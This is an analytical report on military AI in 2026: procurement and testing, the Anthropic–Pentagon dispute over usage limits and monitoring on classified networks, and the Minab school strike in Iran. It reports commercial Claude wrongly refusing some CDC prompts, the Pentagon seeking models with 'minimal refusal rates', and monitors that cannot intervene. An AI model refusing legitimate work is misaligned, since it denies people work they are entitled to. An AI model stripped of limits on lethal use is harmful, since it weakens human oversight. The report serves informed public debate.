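Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point about delay. A program that takes two years to approve may be obsolete when soldiers receive it, and they may use unapproved tools while they wait, as some did in Ukraine.

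Admiral Frank Bradley heads US Special Operations Command, whose forces were among the first users of Maven. At a conference in Tampa in spring 2026, he said that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations. SecurityWeek reports that he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend". Task & Purpose reports that he compared this with the first person to use a sling, who had to trust that the stone would hit the target. He also promised that a human would always be in the loop.

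The two men disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Bradley did not ask for slower purchasing. But his condition requires evidence, which setting a deployment deadline does not produce. Trust alone would not meet the condition either. The West Point cadets followed software more readily when researchers described it as well tested, although it was right no more often. Using targeting software may not provide the evidence either, because a commander may never find out whether the person it identified was a fighter.

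### Britain

Britain is spending heavily too. Its 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that Air Chief Marshal Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, has said the side that adopts technology faster will win. The army is already trying out language models and AI agents with soldiers in Estonia.

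On paper, the British rules for AI are stricter than Hegseth's strategy. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive requires a risk rating for each system on a five-level scale, tests at the limits of its intended use and beyond, and further checks whenever someone modifies the model. Each military command has a senior officer responsible for applying these principles. In November 2025 the ministry also began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares suppliers' models under realistic and hostile conditions.

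CSIS found that contracts and staffing have not caught up. The directive asks for monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but nothing makes this a contractual duty. The Arena has no permanent funding, and there is no defined process for using its results to monitor systems in service. AI expertise has had little influence on purchasing decisions. The UK Parliament's Defence Committee has called the country's defence AI sector "under-developed", which makes it harder to find independent testers as well as suppliers.

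The criticism sharpened after two agreements in August and September 2026. On 24 August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, secured access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where Britain can train its systems on battlefield data. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In October, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. It argued that rapid investment without such safeguards might undermine the security it is meant to provide. It also described fears in Westminster that an American "kill switch" could disable systems on which Britain depends.

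The 2024 directive already requires testing, so a second order to test would add little. It would help more if the ministry published which systems it had tested and which had failed. Outsiders could then judge whether the three-month procurement lane leaves enough time for the directive's checks.

### Did constraint make Russian weapons deadlier?

In an article the US Army War College published in August 2026, Ruzic argues that shortages and pressure forced Russia to make better choices than abundance allowed the West to make. The article compares three models of buying military AI. Western countries put testing, certification and accountability first and take five to ten years to field a weapon. Russia fields weapons early and fixes them within weeks as operators report problems. China moves commercial AI into military use through state planning, although Ruzic infers much of this from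 signs visible from outside. The article treats Ukraine as a separate case because Ukraine's system depends on a threat to the country's existence.

Most of the evidence concerns the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent hit their targets, which included guns, radars and air-defence launchers, some worth millions of dollars.

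The hit rate is one side's claim about its own weapon. Trackers of this kind rely heavily on video that the attacker chooses to release, and an army has little reason to publish its misses. Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy limits outside checks on failure rates.

Even an accurate figure would not show that the Lancet is deadlier than Western weapons, because the article gives no hit rate for a comparable one. Instead, it invents a comparison in which a $30 million Reaper drone destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, while a $30,000 munition destroys one target for a tenth of that. If 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit, each hit costs about $39,000 to $45,000 in munitions, before the cost of the reconnaissance drone that often finds the target. The Reaper's figure depends on the assumed 100 targets and leaves out the cost of its missiles and the value of its surveillance.

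The claim about causes is weaker still. The Lancet contains smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules, and Ruzic accepts that interruptions in supply reduce its quality. Russia has also been at war throughout, unlike most Western forces, and that alone would explain much of the faster learning. The article's own example of the AI-guided Bumblebee drone also weakens the claim, because the drone was developed quickly with plenty of money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions in Ukraine by spring 2025.

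Ruzic partly anticipates this by distinguishing lack of resources, which can harm a weapon, from operational pressure, which can improve it. That argument is better than the title suggests, but it no longer depends on scarcity. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that manufacturers improve weapons faster when they hear from users every week. An army can arrange weekly feedback without giving up its tests.

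Ruzic recommends permanent test sites with allies at war, and would keep ethics boards but have them decide in 72 hours instead of six months. Three days may be enough to review the plan for an experiment, but not to measure how often a system is wrong. A trial at the Ukrainian front would test resistance to jamming better than any test range at home, but it would show little about how a system performs around civilians if most of them had already left.

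The article's proposed measure, cost per confirmed effect, counts targets destroyed but does not subtract civilians or friendly soldiers killed by mistake, so a cheap weapon that often hits the wrong target could score well.

### Approving software that keeps changing

A one-time approval is reliable only if the product the army uses is the one it tested. A supplier that updates its program every week would release about 13 new versions during a three-month purchase and 52 during the first year of use. Performance can also decline without any update, as the enemy and the terrain change. CSIS warns that a system that did well in tests can fail six months later.

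Legal review has the same problem, because Additional Protocol I requires it only for "new" weapons, means or methods of warfare and does not define "new". Goussac and Boulanin point out that it is unclear when an AI system that changes in small steps becomes new. A supplier could use a dozen updates to turn a program that finds tanks into one that finds people, even though no single update seemed large enough to need a legal review.

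Armies could match the check to the change.

| Change | Check before release |
| --- | --- |
| New screen layout | Short trial with operators, since a confusing display can cause errors |
| Model retrained on new images | Automatic rerun of stored test cases, then a limited release |
| New terrain or new enemy tactics, same software | Fresh test cases from the new conditions |
| New type of target, or less human approval | Full trial and a new legal review |

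If a program makes no mistakes in a series of independent test cases, its true error rate is probably below three divided by the number of cases (with 95 per cent confidence). It therefore takes about 300 faultless cases to show an error rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1 per cent. Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high where real targets are rare, as they were for the Patriot batteries in 2003.

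A computer can rerun a test on 3,000 stored images overnight, but collecting images that resemble the current battlefield and establishing what each one shows is slow. The army also has to hide some of the images from the supplier, who could otherwise train the program to pass the test. Britain could reserve part of its Ukrainian data for testing instead of using all of it for training.

None of this works unless the contract gives the army the necessary rights. According to CSIS, Britain's standard contract terms cover patents, designs and technical documents, but not training data, system settings or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Without access to these, a ministry may be unable to retest a version on its own or return to an earlier one. Contracts could also set a maximum error rate, require notice of every change, and make the supplier pay for repairs and retesting.

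The presidential memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The main purpose is to stop suppliers from disabling or restricting their products, but the approval requirement would also let a commander refuse an untested update.

Ruzic wants to go further and pay suppliers for confirmed results in battle. This would reward weapons that work, but it would also give suppliers a financial reason to count a doubtful hit as a success. Someone other than the supplier would have to confirm the results, and the contract would have to reduce payment when a weapon hits the wrong target.

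An army can use logs to decide when to test a system again. If each entry records the software version, the output and the operator's decision, the army can see, for example, that operators began rejecting twice as many recommendations after an update, and go back to the previous version while engineers investigate. Wrong recommendations that operators accept are harder to find. The log will contain an approved target and a completed strike, and the army won't know that the target was wrong unless it also collects reports from the place it hit.

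## 2024 to 2026: AI companies' limits on military use and the dispute with the Pentagon

When President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to keep control of changes to the AI they depend on, the Pentagon had already been in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for months. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded that it allow every lawful use. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

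### How general-purpose models reached classified networks

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024 and that Google dropped a similar ban a year later. Anthropic instead wrote looser terms for national security customers. By January 2026 these allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

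Claude was the first leading AI model on classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there through its AI platform, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Claude then supplied the language-model functions of the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting platform. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work.

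In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes. But Poulson reports that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's contract.

The Intercept sued for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that having companies report their own risks was a conflict of interest.

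### Three ways to limit use

A supplier can forbid a use in the contract, train the model to refuse it, or monitor customers and cut off those who break the rules. When the military runs the model on a classified network, the supplier cannot see how it is used. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which describes Claude Gov, gives the clearest public account of what control the supplier still has.

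| Method | What it can do in general | What it can do on a classified network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Forbid a use and give the supplier grounds to object or withdraw | The same, but Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so it may never learn of a breach |
| Model behaviour | Make the model refuse certain requests | Works without contact with the supplier, but the military tests each version before approving it |
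| Access and monitoring | Detect harmful use and sometimes stop it | Software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene |

Anthropic's two limits were contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically. It could not alter or shut down a deployed model. To change how Claude behaved, it had to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would then test.

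Training a model to refuse requests is an imprecise way to limit its use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model also cannot always detect how its answer will be used. A request to check a picture for a tank looks the same whether an analyst or a weapon will act on the reply.

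The Pentagon has tried to limit refusals too. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Neither side has released the final text, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes the wording.

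### From contract talks to a ban

The court order also gives the most complete account of the dispute, much of it from emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon asked for an *any-lawful-use clause*, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything legal, regardless of the supplier's limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

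From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made the clause compulsory in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Six days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" how the Pentagon conducts operations.

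Mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals ruling, says that media reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

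Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

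Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went well beyond refusing to buy Claude, because it would have stopped defence contractors from using it even to write advertisements.

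Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws. It was narrower than his announcement and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the two legal grounds, which it had to do in separate courts. One is section 3252 of the military code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly and allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

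| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the section 3252 designation |
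| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic negotiated in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not. The government did not rebut this evidence, and argued instead that a future version of Claude might be "poisoned".

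Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk and that officials had skipped required steps, including a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude and noted that the department could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. In September the majority held that under the 2018 act, a company counts as a risk if it may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even if it has no hostile motive.

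The majority also held that it did not matter that Anthropic has no remote switch, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that because the act lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, it covers deception but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

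The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their rulings suggest. They applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They do disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. This fits the timing, because the break came at the deadline for accepting the clause. Lin's finding better explains why officials attacked the company's rhetoric and why Hegseth first tried to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business. Officials may have had both motives.

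The majority's argument about future versions would apply to every AI company, because they all shape their models through training. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic differed from other AI companies mainly in its willingness to refuse.

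On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. The court had not announced a decision by then, so at the start of December the 2018-act designation apparently still stood, while the section 3252 designation did not.

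A win might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. On 10 September, Michael said the military had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, and had moved Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What OpenAI, Google and SpaceX accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. It agreed to let its systems be used for any lawful purpose but said it had negotiated the right to build technical guardrails into them, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a risk.

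OpenAI says its signed contract rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions". On paper, these limits are at least as strict as Anthropic's two. The Intercept argues that the contract's wording still lets the government do whatever it considers legal.

The surveillance clause shows how that could happen. Tech Policy Press quotes a version that requires the military to follow a list of existing laws and forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This wording would allow monitoring under some constraint, and the listed laws already applied to the military. After a backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on further protections but had not formally signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change on 3 March.

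| Supplier | Any lawful use? | Limits and safeguards on public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Refused | Contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Three stated red lines, technical guardrails, company engineers working with the military |
| SpaceX (xAI's Grok models) | Accepted | None known |
| Google | Reportedly accepted | None known for classified use |

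OpenAI defended its deal as safer than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The claim is reasonable in principle, because a guardrail inside the model or an engineer on site may catch problems that a contract alone would miss. The contract allows OpenAI's engineers to work even at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. But their stated job is to help the military use the system, and the government has redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and the public has no way to tell whether he or OpenAI is right.

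Less is known about the other companies. TechYes (2026) says that xAI agreed to "lawful" use and cites a report that Google agreed to much the same terms. The Google and xAI documents released to The Intercept contain no oversight section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI (SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026)).

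### The case for letting the government decide

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can forbid one lawful use could later forbid another, perhaps to please investors or a foreign customer. Some critics of military AI share this concern, including Khlaaf, who called it worrying that private corporations can make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations".

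There is also a practical argument that a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, that was a bad proposal, because no officer can wait for a company's permission in the middle of an attack. The record contains no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions.

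The Pentagon had also let itself depend on one company. Michael told reporters that this would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because any single model might fall behind its rivals.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but much weaker reasons to declare the company a security risk. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and using several suppliers avoids dependence on one company without punishing it.

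### The case for the maker's limits

Anthropic bases its argument about weapons on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. Anthropic has seen more of Claude's failures than any customer has, and a buyer who ignores its warning takes a known risk.

But a company is not entitled to a veto just because it knows where its model fails. The Pentagon could consider the warning, run its own tests and decide. It also knows more than Anthropic about the conditions in which it would use a weapon. A limit based on reliability should be lifted once the model passes a suitable test, so the two sides could have argued about what that test should be instead of the principle.

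The argument about surveillance is different because better software would make the problem worse. Anthropic said AI enables surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". Watching someone closely used to take many people, which limited how many targets a government could watch. If software removes that limit before Congress responds, a promise to obey the law will protect people less than it once did.

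A clause that limits the military to "lawful" uses also restricts it less than it seems to. The blogger inrearkansas explains in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that a use that is only arguably illegal does not breach such a clause, and that courts have settled few questions of national security law. The department can change its own regulations almost whenever it likes. Since Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, an any-lawful-use clause largely lets the department set its own limits on them.

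The government's best reply is that Congress should fix gaps in the law. That is right, but until Congress acts, a company has no general duty to sell its product for a use it thinks dangerous.

### Private terms as a form of public control

Anthropic's limits would have restricted less than the publicity suggested. They did not cover decision-support systems, so they allowed Claude's use in Maven. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. Under the same terms, a military could have built a system like Lavender to rate foreigners as potential targets, as long as a person approved each strike.

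The Pentagon could also avoid these limits easily. It found other suppliers within hours and moved most of its classified work within about seven months. A company's refusal can stop a government only if its rivals also refuse or its product is irreplaceable, and an irreplaceable product gives the government more reason to force the company to comply.

The September ruling, if it survives, makes it riskier for companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for technology companies that work with the military. CCIA, an industry association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but Henderson's dissent argues similarly that the next supplier must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That discourages companies from putting limits in writing, even when they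 have good technical grounds for them.

Private terms are also hard to examine. Obtaining even redacted contracts took a lawsuit, and OpenAI negotiated changes to its surveillance terms within days, without public debate or a vote. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies they have a financial stake in. A company can also loosen its own rules when the market changes, as OpenAI and Google did.

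A statute would bind every supplier and every defence secretary until Congress changed it. The Senate's defence bill, with its rule on human judgment, is a step towards such a statute. Suppliers would still have useful knowledge, and the law could require them to give the Pentagon and Congress their test results for the uses they consider unsafe, so that people with the authority to act would have the evidence.

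## 2026: AI targeting in the war with Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump's order against Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude model was still running in the Maven Smart System when the bombing began. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

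The school was on a target list because of an old intelligence record that neither the people nor the software handling it corrected. Nobody has produced evidence that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building.

### How Maven turns data into strikes

Project Maven began in 2017 as image recognition for drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines the results with many other kinds of data on a single map. CSIS pieced together how it works from public demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents.

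1. The software gathers drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has since grown significantly.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each likely target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The user selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
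5. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. The user watches the result through the same sensors.

Language models let users question this material in ordinary language. They also summarise documents, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list every target of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

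An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures without citing a trial. Much of the gain comes from reducing the work of collecting data and moving it between systems. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same job once took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand.

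CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". That depends on whether staff use the time they save to examine targets or to attack more of them, as Israeli officers described happening in Gaza.

The best-known evidence of Maven's productivity comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that hunted short-lived targets in the 2003 Iraq war. But the smaller cell relied on data, labels and target records that other people had prepared, and it could not recheck all of them, so the exercises do not show that 20 people can do all the work of 2,000. The comparison also concerns targets that appear suddenly, whereas many of the targets on the first day in Iran were fixed sites.

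Older Pentagon data show why analysts have to check the yellow boxes. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, so current models may do better.

### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

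On 8 April the White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Klare's breakdown includes over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, together less than two-fifths of the total. The White House called all the targets legitimate, but The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

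A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Over the 38 days, the average was about 342 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. That was lower than the 429 a day that Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

The 86 seconds is the average time between targets, not the time anyone spent reviewing one. Planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war, and a large staff can check many at once. If 100 reviewers had each spent 12 hours on the first 1,000 targets, they could have given each target an average of 72 minutes, while ten reviewers could have given each about seven. The Pentagon has not said how many reviewers there were or how long they worked. Even the actual average review time could mislead, because staff might study a bunker in a city for hours and only glance at a naval base that had been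 on the list for years.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal review of such a base. Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. On this account, AI would have checked the Minab site for changes only if a person had already become suspicious.

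### The morning of 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the state or to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Some pupils were children of officers at the IRGC naval base next door, and others came from the surrounding area, where most people belong to the Baluch minority. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest account of the attack.

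The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., they called parents to collect their children. At 10.15, state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and headed for the supermarket, leaving behind two young relatives who were waiting for their own father. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

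Counting the dead took months because Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Airwars eventually identified 157 of them by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members and five parents. Airwars puts the total at between 157 and 168. Some early reports gave 175 or more, and Iranian state media at one point reported 168 children and 14 adults. Iran's government also used the victims for propaganda, which is another reason to prefer a list of names to its totals.

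The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and that experts identified Tomahawk fragments shown on Iranian state media. Only the United States is known to have used this missile in the war. The US military's first inquiry also found US forces responsible, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

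### How the building stayed on the target list

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Its conversion was visible in satellite images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a Washington Post analysis of such images, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 public ones going back 25 years. The following history draws on these sources and on the reports by ProPublica, Livingstone and the Associated Press.

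| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| By 2013 | Maps mark the building as a school |
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the base, and the school gets separate entrances |
| 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notices that the building is a school |
| 2022 | New walls separate a nearby clinic from the surrounding buildings |
| 2025 | The Pentagon cuts the staff who update its list of protected sites |
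| 2026 | US forces strike the compound |

The analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. At least two other intelligence databases have also never been connected to the target database.

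The error in the Minab record fits a wider pattern of problems with the official database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area already existed. Old images may explain why the record looked normal to a busy reviewer, but anyone who examined them closely could have seen signs of a school.

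The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, and had not given Iran's navy a high priority. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a March New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, explains that when the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer imagery or data from another agency. Schwartz reported in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that in March investigators did not yet fully understand why this verification had failed.

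Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs.

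### Cuts to civilian protection

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, largely because of the mistaken drone strike in Kabul the year before. About 200 people worked on it, around 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before an attack they were supposed to map where civilians lived, worked and gathered, and to update the no-strike list of protected sites. If an attack went wrong, they were supposed to investigate and use the findings in training.

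Hegseth cut most of this work in 2025. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of it was gone, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created the special office to prevent such accidents. Hegseth had also dismissed the armed forces' top lawyers.

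The evidence that the cuts caused the strike is mixed. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until he lost his job, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work on the no-strike lists. He also said the list was already well known to be out of date while he worked there. The wrong record had gone uncorrected since at least 2019, including for about two years while the centre existed. The Pentagon has not said whether the school was on the no-strike list.

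The cuts removed one of the last chances to catch the error. Former staff say that under the old plan, specialists would have begun mapping civilian sites in Iran months before the war. Checking a building beside a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would have been an obvious part of that work. Bryant openly opposes Hegseth's policies, but the people who described the inquiry to Bloomberg made a similar point. They said civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

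Critics of the programme had argued that the law of war and ordinary targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. The Minab strike counts against the first argument, since the ordinary procedure failed. It is weaker evidence against the second, but specialists who correct a list months before a war do not slow down commanders during it.

### Human error or overreliance on AI?

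The public suspected AI almost immediately, partly because of the dispute with Anthropic. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and called it "human error in wartime".

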